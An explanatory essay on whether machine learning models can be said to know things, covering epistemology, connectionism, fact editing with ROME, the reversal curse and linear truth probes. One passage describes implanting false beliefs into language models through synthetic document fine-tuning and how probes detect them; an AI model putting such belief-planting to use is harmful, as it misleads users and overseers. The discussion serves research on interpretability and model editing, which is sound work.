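# How far AI knowledge can be specified and interpreted, compared with human knowledge claims

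## What does it mean to say that a machine learning model knows something?

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples. Engineers choose its general form, and a training procedure then adjusts a very large set of numbers inside it until its outputs fit the examples well. Many such models are neural networks, which pass an input through a long series of simple calculations. The best known are large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People routinely say, for example, that a chatbot knows French history or that a medical program knows what skin cancer looks like. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have worked out in some detail what such a claim requires when it is about a person, but it is much less clear what it requires when it is about a model.

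Researchers who study language models also use the word "know" freely, and *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) calls the usage in their field somewhat haphazard. Under one widely used test, a model knows a fact if it correctly fills the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". But a model may fill that blank with "Berlin" and then complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __" with "Hamburg". The test can't settle whether such a model knows the capital of Germany, because it checks a string of words without defining what knowing is.

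A language model answers "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France. An image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into categories, labels a doctor's photograph of a skin lesion "malignant" with a score of, say, 0.91.

### Propositions and attitudes

In philosophy, a proposition is what a declarative sentence says, which can be true or false. "Paris is the capital of France" and its French translation express the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a state directed at a proposition, and people can have different attitudes to the same one. For example, one person believes that it will rain, another wants it to, and a third merely supposes it will to work out whether the match would go ahead. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adds credence, the numerical counterpart of belief. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance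 of rain has a credence of 0.25 that it will rain.

Belief is the attitude that matters for knowledge, and it involves more than being ready to say the right sentence. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a person who believes that it is raining will typically treat this as true in any relevant reasoning and act accordingly. If someone says it is raining and then hangs the washing outside, we have some reason to doubt that they believe it.

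The answer "Paris" looks like a sentence with most of the words left out. The question supplies the rest, and any English speaker can say which proposition is on offer. With the classifier, a person has to decide what the output claims, and there are several candidates:

- The lesion is malignant.
- A laboratory examination of the tissue would find cancer.
- The doctors who labelled the training photographs would have labelled this one "malignant".
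- This photograph resembles the training photographs that carried that label.

One of these propositions can be true while another is false. If the labelling doctors shared a mistaken habit, for example, the third could be true of a harmless mole. The 0.91 also needs interpreting. It might be something like a credence, or it might only be the product of a formula that forces the scores for all the labels to add up to one. The people who built the system settle which it is, if anyone does, by how they collected the labels and what they tell the clinic to use the score for; nothing in the output settles it. Specifying a piece of knowledge means stating which proposition is held, precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones.

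The contrast between the two systems is smaller than it looks, though. Language models are originally trained to predict words, so Chalmers asks whether their attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world. On the narrow reading, "Paris" means only that "Paris" is a likely next word here. Chalmers calls the question tricky and leans towards the view that language models can represent at least the structure of the non-linguistic world. Whichever view is right, a reader who takes "Paris" to be about a city in France is interpreting the output, but so easily that it does not feel like interpretation.

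### Knowledge as justified true belief

The usual starting point for defining knowledge is the list of conditions with which Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, began. A person S knows a proposition P if and only if

1. P is true,
2. S believes that P, and
3. S is justified in believing that P.

*The Analysis of Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credits the first explicit statement of this analysis to its twentieth-century critics. It calls the idea that philosophers held this view from Plato onwards, which textbooks often repeat, a convenient fiction. The third condition, justification, is meant to rule out luck. Without good evidence or reasoning, a true belief "may as well be a lucky guess", according to *Gettier Problems* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

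Gettier argued that a justified belief can still be true by luck. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job and, without knowing it, also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, yet it seems plain that he does not know it, because his evidence was about the coins in Jones's pocket and the belief is true because of the coins in his own.

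A classifier's output can be correct in much the same way. Suppose the doctors who took the training photographs tended to lay a ruler beside lesions that already worried them. A network could then score well by responding to rulers. When it is shown a malignant lesion next to a ruler, it returns the correct label, and its good test record gives a doctor using it a reason to trust that label. But the network produced the label because of the ruler, and the lesion itself made no difference.

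Fierro and colleagues tried to turn five philosophical definitions of knowledge into tests for language models. In a small demonstration, they tested whether Llama 3, an openly available model from Meta, knows that platypuses are mammals. They used the version with eight billion weights, and the result depended on the definition. The model answered that platypuses are mammals. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. It therefore failed under a strict definition, which requires a believer to also believe everything that follows from the proposition and nothing that contradicts it. It passed under the justified-true-belief definition because it could produce a correct step-by-step explanation, including the remark that platypuses lack some typical mammalian features. It also passed under a pragmatic definition,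 where knowledge is belief that supports mostly correct predictions about relevant matters, since "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always right.

The strict definition is too strict to be very useful here, because nobody believes everything that follows from what they believe. Plenty of people who know what a platypus is would say, if a child asked, that mammals don't lay eggs. A weaker form of the consistency requirement is still reasonable, and the model that switches from Berlin to Hamburg when the wording changes fails even that.

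*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) approaches the belief condition through degrees of confidence, measured as probabilities. It adopts the Bayesian theory of rational belief, under which evidence E that has no bearing on a hypothesis H should not change the probability of H, so P(H | E) = P(H). Language models were confident and accurate when the evidence was true, but irrelevant evidence lowered both their confidence and their accuracy, and they responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. These results are a reason not to treat a model's confidence as a credence in the textbook sense. They are a weaker reason to deny that the model has anything like beliefs, because people also break the Bayesian rules.

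Experts disagree, partly because they do not share a definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% said that current language models do not know anything and 11% said that they do, compared with 31% and 34% of the computer scientists. More respondents thought such models could know things in theory, including 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists. The groups also differed on whether knowledge can be defined as true belief, which 52% of the computer scientists accepted and 49% of the philosophers rejected. The sample is small and the respondents had the models of 2024 in mind, so the figures are better evidence about how people use the word "know" than about models.

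### Knowing how

All of this concerns knowledge that something is the case. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued that philosophers had neglected knowledge of how to do things, and that it does not reduce to knowledge of facts. He imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent can recite them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. A further maxim about when to apply the others would raise the same problem, because he would have to apply that one intelligently too. Ryle argues that this regress stops only if intelligent performance does not depend on first considering a proposition.

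Some philosophers, whom Ryle's followers call intellectualists, disagree. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson proposed in 2001 that knowing how to do something is knowing, of some way of doing it, that it is a way to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, intellectualists can answer the regress by pointing out that people often act on what they know without contemplating it first, as when someone turns a doorknob on the way out of a room. A harder case for them is a learner at a pool whose instructor points to a swimmer and says "that is a way in which you could swim too". The learner correctly believes this but would still drown. Intellectualists usually reply that the learner grasps the proposition by observation, whereas a swimmer grasps it practically. Critics find the notion of a practical way of grasping a proposition obscure.

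Whether Ryle or the intellectualists are right, a written sentence leaves out what the swimmer has and the learner lacks. If Ryle is right, skill is not made of propositions. If the intellectualists are right, it is, but giving someone the written proposition still does not give them the skill. Knowledge that shows in performance but that its holder cannot fully put into words is called tacit knowledge. The lesion classifier looks like an extreme case, since it sorts photographs but cannot state any rules for doing so. Ryle did allow that one can always explain, in principle if not in practice, why a skilled performer tends to succeed. People who try to interpret neural networks are betting that the same is true of a classifier, and that such explanations can eventually be given in practice.

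### Weights and activations

What a network has learned sits in its weights. A network consists of layers, and each layer contains many simple units. A unit takes in a list of numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, multiplies each by a weight of its own, adds up the results together with a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + … + b)

For a given input, the outputs of all the units in one layer form a list of numbers called an activation, which the next layer takes as its own input. During training, over a very large number of examples, a procedure compares the network's final output with the desired one and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. The activations are different for every input and are discarded once the calculation is over.

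For the lesion classifier, the first list of numbers records the brightness and colour of each point in the photograph, and the last contains one score per label. A language model is more elaborate but works on the same principle. It turns each piece of the question into a list of numbers, carries those lists through dozens of layers, and ends with a score for every piece of text that could come next, with "Paris" near the top. The file of weights contains billions of numbers and no sentence about France. The numbers that contribute to "Paris" also contribute to the model's grammar and spelling, so the file has no visible division that matches Ryle's distinction between facts and skills.

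Chalmers suggests that if a neural network had beliefs, its weights would encode them, and its activations would encode passing judgements. He is applying a distinction philosophers make between dispositional attitudes, which a person has even when not thinking about them, and occurrent ones, which are active at the moment. Chalmers believes that Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep, so that belief is dispositional. When he actively judges that France has won more medals than Australia, the judgement is occurrent. Similarly, a language model's belief about Paris, if it has one, would be in the weights all the time, but a judgement to that effect would occur in the activations only while the model is processing something relevant. This narrows down where to look for beliefs, but leaves open which of the billions of weights to examine and how to recognise a belief in them.

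### Concepts are not enough

Chalmers defines interpreting an AI system as explaining what it is doing in terms a human can understand. Researchers may do this by studying which inputs lead to which outputs, or by studying the system's internal mechanisms. Chalmers separates two aims within the work on what a system represents. The aim of conceptual interpretability is to find out which concepts a system uses, such as *cat*, *election* or *Golden Gate Bridge*. The aim of propositional interpretability is to find out the system's attitudes to propositions, for instance whether it believes that the Golden Gate Bridge is large.

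Identifying every concept active in an AI system can still leave out what people most want to know. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Identifying the proposition is not sufficient either, because a system may represent a state of affairs as something that has happened or as something to bring about. For example, a system might register that lenders often refuse loans to a certain group, or it might have those refusals as a goal.

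The less dramatic examples have the same gap. Activity corresponding to *Paris*, *capital* and *France* would presumably appear even when a language model processed the sentence "Paris is not the capital of France". A researcher who found that the lesion classifier responds to irregular borders would have identified a concept it uses, or something close to one, but would not yet know which of the four propositions listed earlier the classifier's label stands for.

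Chalmers answers the objection that AI systems have no minds, and therefore no attitudes to find, by using what he calls generalized propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. A thermostat has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. This is a fair way to let the research proceed, but the second condition on knowledge is belief, and a thermostat's state falls well short of belief. Someone who substitutes generalized attitudes for beliefs has also changed what "knowledge" means, and should explain how much of the ordinary notion is left.

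### Specified, interpreted, justified

People discussing whether models know things tend to conflate three questions about a model's output. Can anyone specify the content by stating which proposition is at issue? Can anyone interpret the model and explain how it arrived at the output? Is the output justified, so that people have good grounds for relying on it?

These questions can have different answers for the same output. The content of "Paris" is easy to state, at least on the ordinary reading, without looking inside the network. There can also be excellent grounds for relying on the answer, since anyone can check it in an atlas. Yet we may lack a full explanation of how billions of weights produced the word. The ruler-reading classifier is the reverse case, since a simple interpretation is available and shows that the label deserves no trust.

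Fierro and colleagues' definitions for language models show how easily the questions merge. Their version of justified true belief counts a model as justified when the model, or its inference to the proposition, is "partially interpretable". This makes interpretability part of justification by definition. Epistemologists generally ask less of people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge*, the third condition requires that the belief be justified, but the believer need not have done anything to justify it. Perhaps models should face a higher standard than people, but that needs an argument, and building the standard into a definition makes the argument hard to see.

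The difficulty in the second question is called epistemic opacity, a term from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". The same program can therefore be opaque to a doctor and transparent to its programmer, or opaque to someone this year and not the next. Humphreys also defines a stronger kind, essential opacity, in which the person's nature makes it impossible to know all those elements. He holds that most computational science is essentially opaque to humans, because the calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand.

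Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, take the relevant elements to be the steps of a justification and identify two ways of failing to know them. A person may lack access to the steps, or may have access but be unable to survey them, meaning to check them all in the time a human could spend. Outsiders have no access to a language model's calculation when a company keeps the weights private, and even when the weights are published and anyone can read every number, nobody can survey the calculation. Neural networks are also more opaque in one respect than the simulations Humphreys had in mind. A climate scientist who cannot follow the computation at least started from equations that people wrote and understood, whereas training produces a network's weights with no stated meaning.

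How much this matters depends on which elements count as relevant, and Humphreys allows that to vary with the kind of process. He notes an old dispute over whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and output to know that the display shows something real. Durán and Formanek accept that simulations are essentially opaque but still think researchers can be justified in believing the results. They appeal to a form of reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if no one can explain the process.

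## Does a network store facts one by one?

If a neural network has lasting beliefs and, as Chalmers suggests, they are in its weights, each belief might have its own place there, as in a card catalogue, where a librarian can remove one book's card without changing the others. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that some neural networks store nothing in this way, and that if human memory works like those networks, people have no beliefs either.

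Connectionism is the approach of modeling the mind with neural networks. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires. An eliminativist about something holds that it does not exist. Most people are now eliminativists about witches, and chemists are eliminativists about phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning things.

### What everyday psychology says about beliefs

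According to Ramsey and colleagues, folk psychology gives beliefs three properties:

- **Functionally discrete.** A person can gain or lose a single belief. Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and he has forgotten nothing else.
- **Semantically interpretable.** Each belief is a belief that something in particular is the case, and everyday generalisations rely on that content. For example, people who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby.
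- **Causally active.** A particular belief can produce an inference or an action while others lie idle. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler claim that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have used the belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both, and folk psychology assumes that there is a fact about which.

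*Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (Egan, 1995) qualifies the first property by pointing out that beliefs rarely come or go strictly one at a time. For example, someone who forgets that he unplugged the phone also forgets that he unplugged something. Egan still accepts that folk psychology is committed to something close to these three claims.

### Sixteen propositions, then seventeen

Ramsey and colleagues built a small network, Network A, with sixteen input units, four hidden units between input and output, and one output unit. It has 68 weights and five added constants. They encoded each proposition as sixteen binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for the attribute, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for ten true propositions, such as "Fish have gills", and below 0.1 for six false ones, such as "Cats have gills".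 The trained network also gave the right output for two propositions outside the training set, high for "Cats have legs" and low for "Cats have scales".

All these outputs depend on the same few weights, and each weight helps to encode many propositions. No part of the network represents only "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether that proposition played a role when the network classified "Cats have paws", although the corresponding question does make sense for Clouseau.

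They then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". B's weights differed from A's throughout, and no identifiable part of the difference corresponded to the new proposition, so adding it was unlike adding a card to a catalogue. Networks trained on other slightly different lists would differ again. The networks that classify "Dogs have fur" as true therefore have nothing in common that can be described in terms of weights and units, whereas folk psychology treats the people who believe that dogs have fur as a genuine kind.

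This comparison is weaker than it looks because, as Ramsey and colleagues describe it, they trained B the way they had trained A instead of adding a proposition to A. Training usually starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions could easily have different weights throughout, too. A better test would change one proposition in a network that has already learned the others and see what else changes.

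Ramsey and colleagues' conclusion applies to people only if human memory resembles networks in which information is spread across many units and no single unit represents anything recognisable. Such networks must also describe thought itself, not merely the mechanism that implements it. Ramsey and colleagues took no position on whether human memory is like that.

### Beliefs at a higher level of description

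The idea that single units stand for nothing recognisable comes from Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), which called such networks subsymbolic. In his account, a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. He cites a network that turned English verbs into their past tenses. Its input for "go" was a large pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". He holds that exact laws apply only to the units, and that descriptions in terms of ordinary concepts are possible but incomplete, informal or imprecise.

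This is less drastic than eliminativism. Smolensky compares the older, symbol-based theories of the mind to classical mechanics and connectionism to quantum mechanics, and few people think quantum mechanics shows that tables don't exist. Ramsey and colleagues prefer a comparison with caloric, a nonexistent fluid that physicists once thought was heat. They admit there is no general rule for telling whether a new theory shows that the old theory's entities don't exist or only corrects what people thought about them.

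Critics offered several candidates for the missing beliefs, including an encoding that nobody had yet noticed. Similarly, a word processor may scatter a sentence across many memory addresses, making it hard to find by inspecting the memory, but someone who knew the system could delete that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that such an encoding would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought the critics had to show that one was likely.

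Other critics identified individual beliefs with activation patterns. "Dogs have fur" gives Network A's four hidden units the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and no other proposition gives exactly those values. But activations are too short-lived to be beliefs, so the critics suggested that a lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that dispositions last but all rest on the same weights, so there is no obvious way to say that one disposition was at work on a given occasion and another was not.

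The philosopher Andy Clark proposed that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. When someone sees a car crash and phones for help, her belief that there has been a crash caused the call. Her belief that cats have fur is irrelevant, since she would have phoned without it. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich objected that this test gives the wrong answer about Clouseau. If he reasoned from his belief about the train, he might still have reached the same conclusion without it by remembering the hotel. The test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train played no causal role. This is a problem for Clark's test, but it arises for any event with a backup cause, whatever the cause is made of.

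Egan has what seems to me the better reply, because she goes after the step from "spread out" to "inactive".

A network can represent a proposition across many weights at once, and that representation can still affect the output. Egan compares it with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which causes the disease although the complex of chemicals that makes up the gene probably has no special significance in biochemistry. She also cites a simple network, by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, in which a modeller can add or delete one representation even though it is spread across the network.

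Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell found that networks with different structures develop strongly similar activation patterns when trained on the same task, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism. This is one answer to the claim that networks with the same information share nothing. In 2007, Nicholas Shea proposed that content belongs to the clusters these patterns form, which researchers can compare across networks. Stich himself came to doubt the last step of the eliminativist argument. He argued that even if folk psychology is wrong about a great deal, it does not follow that beliefs do not exist, and that the claim that they do not exist may have no definite truth value.

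### Tracing a fact through a language model

These replies show that a distributed network could contain separable beliefs. Whether a trained language model does is an empirical question, and Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced an influential way to investigate it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, causal tracing, is an intervention that changes an internal state and measures the effect on the output. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes the three runs it requires. Suppose the model correctly completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

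1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally. The researchers record its activations and the probability it gives to "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that stand for "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the corrupted run with restoration, they keep the noise but put back one activation from the clean run, at one word position and one layer. They then measure how much of the lost probability returns.

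Repeating the third run for every position and layer shows which states matter. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the probability of the correct answer fell by an average of about 19 percentage points over a thousand facts. Restoring a single state, at the last piece of the subject's name in a middle layer, recovered almost 9 of those points on average.

Each layer of such a model has an attention block, which moves information between word positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Further tests pointed to the feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a two-layer toy model, where the first feed-forward block scored higher than the second.

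However, causal tracing restores activations, while a model's lasting knowledge is in its weights. A state may matter because the model retrieves the fact there or because information retrieved elsewhere passes through it, so causal tracing alone doesn't show where the fact is stored.

### Rewriting one fact

Meng and colleagues therefore tried to change facts at the places they had found. Their editing method, ROME, treats one matrix of weights in a feed-forward block, W, as a kind of lookup table. The subject's name produces a list of numbers k, the key. Multiplying it by W gives another list, the value, which later layers use to produce facts about the subject. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, an editor does the following:

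1. Run many short texts ending in "Eiffel Tower" through the model and average the keys. Call the result k*.
2. Search for a value v* that makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome".
3. Replace W with a new matrix W′ that turns k* into v* and disturbs other keys as little as possible.

The new matrix is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

where C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. Multiplying W′ by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which is v*, as required. For a key k belonging to an unrelated subject, (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk should be close to zero, so the value barely changes. The edit can alter every number in the matrix slightly. There is no Eiffel Tower weight, just as Ramsey and colleagues would have predicted, but an editor can still single out the association, which is what Egan said was possible.

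Meng and colleagues tested the method on thousands of false facts, including 7,500 in GPT-2 XL. They counted an edit as successful if the model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The model already did this for 22% of the facts before editing, and for practically all of them afterwards. On paraphrases, the share rose from 25% to 96%. They also checked neighbouring subjects that shared the old answer, as the Louvre shares "Paris" with the Eiffel Tower. The model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the false one for 78% of these before editing and 75% after.

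Fine-tuning, which is ordinary further training on the new fact, was much less selective. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, it installed every new fact but left nearly 90% of the neighbouring prompts wrong. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, can edit up to 10,000 facts at once, according to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*.

ROME worked best at the last piece of the subject's name in the middle layers, where tracing had also found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* For each fact in GPT-J, they measured the tracing effect at different layers and how well an edit at each layer worked. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best where that fact's tracing effect is largest.

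Tracing results barely helped predict whether a ROME edit would succeed. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Some layers were good places to edit even for facts that tracing had located elsewhere. An edit can evidently override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact was stored.

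### If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome

A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would change their mind about other things too. They would expect:

- to find the tower in Italy, among people speaking Italian
- to need a train or a plane to get there from the Louvre
- to see it in a list of Rome's landmarks and not in a list of Paris's
- to find the same tower under its French name, la tour Eiffel

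They would still think that the tower is made of iron and that the Louvre is in Paris.

Roi Cohen and colleagues tested such consequences with 5,000 edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). The editing methods often changed the target fact but failed to make consistent changes to the facts that depended on it. They were particularly weak on questions that combined the new fact with another one, such as a question about the tower's country. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights.

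Edits can also affect unrelated text. In *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models*, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues describe a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome. Given the text "The Louvre is cool. Obama was born in", the model continued with "Rome". The edit had made "Rome" a likely word whenever the Louvre had been mentioned, which is quite different from a belief about where the museum is.

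*Representation Shattering in Transformers* suggests that some of the wider damage occurs because entities share a structure, which an edit can damage if it ignores that structure. The researchers trained small models on an invented set of entities with systematic relations between them, so that changing one fact ought to change others. Editing a single fact distorted the models' representations of entities that the edit was not about, and made the models worse at recalling and inferring other facts. This is some support for Ramsey and colleagues' holism.

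Reported success rates for model editing also depend heavily on the test. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues tested editing methods on realistic question answering and found an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. They traced much of the gap to the earlier practice of feeding the model the correct answer word by word as it responded.

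### Facts that work in one direction

The ROME equation changes what the model produces from the words "Eiffel Tower". It does not directly change what the model produces from "Rome", so there is no particular reason to expect the tower to appear in a list of Rome's landmarks. Ordinary training has a similar limitation.

Lukas Berglund and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Reversal Curse*, also from 2023. They fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 97% of the time when the training sentences put the description before the name. It almost never did when the name came first, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

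The effect was milder for facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. The invented facts are cleaner evidence because the researchers could not control what GPT-4 had read about real people, and the web presumably contains many more sentences that name the celebrity first.

"Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" and "*Abyssal Melodies* was composed by Hawthorne" express the same proposition. If training had stored that proposition, the models should have been able to answer whether the question named the composer or the piece. They seem to have learned something more like a one-way association from one piece of text to another. People also have trouble with reversal, such as reciting the alphabet backwards, but someone who has learned who composed a piece can usually also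 say what that person composed.

The models can reverse a fact when it appears in the prompt, so the difficulty comes from what training puts into the weights, not from a general inability to see that the two sentences are equivalent. In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models generalised more flexibly from text in the prompt than from fine-tuning on the same text. Models generalised better from fine-tuning when the researchers first had a model write out some of the inferences from the text and added them to the training data.

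Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had already shown, in *Physics of Language Models*, that a model's ability to answer questions about facts it has memorized depends heavily on the form of the training text. They generated biographies of 100,000 fictional people, with details such as birthplace, university and employer, and trained models on them from scratch. They then taught the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, the models could reproduce the biographies but answered only about 10% of the test questions correctly. With five versions per person, which varied the wording and sentence order, they answered about 97% correctly.

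The facts about each person were the same in both cases. A model trained on one biography per person could complete the passage that gave someone's birthplace, but it could not answer a question about it. Whether a network has stored a fact therefore depends on which uses of the fact count as storing it.

### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Stewart Slocum and colleagues tested this point in their 2025 paper *Believe It or Not*, which measures what they call belief depth in three ways. They check whether an implanted fact affects related tasks, including rough numerical estimates several steps removed from it. They also check whether the model keeps to the fact when it is challenged or told to scrutinise its own answers. Finally, they use probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations, to see whether the model represents the fact as it represents things it learned normally.

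Direct edits to the weights did badly on these measures, and so did instructing the model to treat the fact as true. A third method, synthetic document fine-tuning, often did well. It uses a language model to write many varied documents, such as articles and reports, all written as if the false fact were true, and then trains the target model on them. Many of the resulting beliefs, if they can be called beliefs, behaved much like the model's genuine knowledge. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's result, since the documents present the fact in many wordings and alongside many of its consequences.

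Such a model comes closer than the edited ones to what folk psychology expects, because researchers can choose a proposition, implant it, and find that the model uses it in inferences they did not train. Implanting a single belief this way is still laborious. Critics of Ramsey and colleagues complained that their networks would need massive retraining to learn a new proposition, whereas Henry can learn where the car keys are from a single remark. A language model can also use a single remark, but only while the remark is in its prompt.

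Synthetic documents also worked less well for facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world. Models tended to stop asserting those facts when challenged, and probes could often tell them apart from genuine knowledge. Roughly the same thing would happen with a person, though it might look like a failure to store facts one by one. Someone who understands physics reasonably well would not come to believe in a new law of gravity just because many articles assumed it, since too many of their other beliefs would have to change.

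## Can a model's judgements of true and false be read from its activations?

Slocum and colleagues' probes could often distinguish facts implanted in a model from facts it had learned normally. The method rests on the assumption that a model's activations differ systematically between true and false sentences, and that a small classifier can detect the difference. If that is right, researchers could find out what a model takes to be true without relying on its answers. In Chalmers's terms, they would be reading occurrent judgements rather than lasting beliefs.

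### How a linear probe works

To build a truth probe, researchers run sentences that they have labelled true or false through a model. For each sentence they record the activation at one layer, usually at the final full stop, because information from the whole sentence can reach that position. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a standard formula for the probe:

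p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the activation and μ is the average activation over the training sentences. Training adjusts only w, the probe's own numbers. The dot means multiplying each number in h − μ by the matching number in w and adding the results, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose activations had only two numbers, w was (2, −1), and h − μ was (1.5, 0.5) for some sentence. The total would be 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the probe would give the sentence a 92% probability of being true. In Llama-3.1-8B, the main model Poulis and colleagues studied, h has 4,096 numbers.

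The list w defines a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction. The further a sentence's activation lies along this direction, the more confidently the probe classifies the sentence as true. Researchers often measure a probe by its AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true sentence higher than a randomly chosen false one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guesswork, and 0 for a probe that puts every pair in the wrong order.

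### Information and use

A successful probe shows that a model's activations carry information about truth, but not that the model uses that information. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) discusses Harding's proposal that an internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the state can be wrong.

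A model that plays the board game Othello shows why both tests matter. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on game transcripts that listed only the moves, and it learned to predict legal moves. Placing a disc flips any opposing discs trapped between it and another disc of the same colour, so a square can change colour many times. Li and colleagues trained probes to recover the contents of every square from the model's activations.

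To judge whether such a probe's score means anything, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares it with a floor, the score that a classifier can reach from a simple description of the input without using the model. For Othello, a description that records which player placed each disc but ignores the flips is enough to get 80% of the squares right. The linear probe for black, white or empty got only 74%, so its score is no evidence that the model keeps track of flips. Neel Nanda and colleagues later trained a linear probe to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's. It got 99% of the squares right, compared with a floor of 81%. The activations did contain information about the flips, but a linear probe could find it only when the researchers described the board from the current player's side.

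Even 99% probe accuracy shows only that the activations contain the information. Li and colleagues had therefore also tested whether the model uses it, by altering the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed. The model's predictions of legal moves changed to match the altered board. The list of moves in the input had not changed, so the model must have been using those activations to work out which moves were legal.

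This test is fairly easy to design because we know how an Othello player should use the state of the board. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that it is harder to say how a model should use a judgement that a sentence is true. A liar, for example, needs true beliefs as much as an honest person does, but uses them to say different things.

### The search for a truth direction

Collin Burns and colleagues began looking for such a direction in 2022 without labelling any sentences as true or false. They paired each statement with its negation and trained the probe to give the two probabilities that add up to about one, without letting both settle at one half. Because the method needs no labels, it could in principle work on questions that nobody can answer yet. But according to Herrmann and Levinstein, other properties also satisfy the requirement, such as being true in some imaginary world,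 and being something that most Westerners believe nearly satisfies it.

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled sentences and reported high accuracy. Later that year Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published what became the best-known case for a linear truth direction. They used short, unambiguous statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". To find the direction, they subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Probes trained on one topic often worked on others. By pushing activations along this direction, they could also make a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

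### Probes that rank negated sentences backwards

Azaria and Mitchell's data contained sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated ones like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations, the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences.

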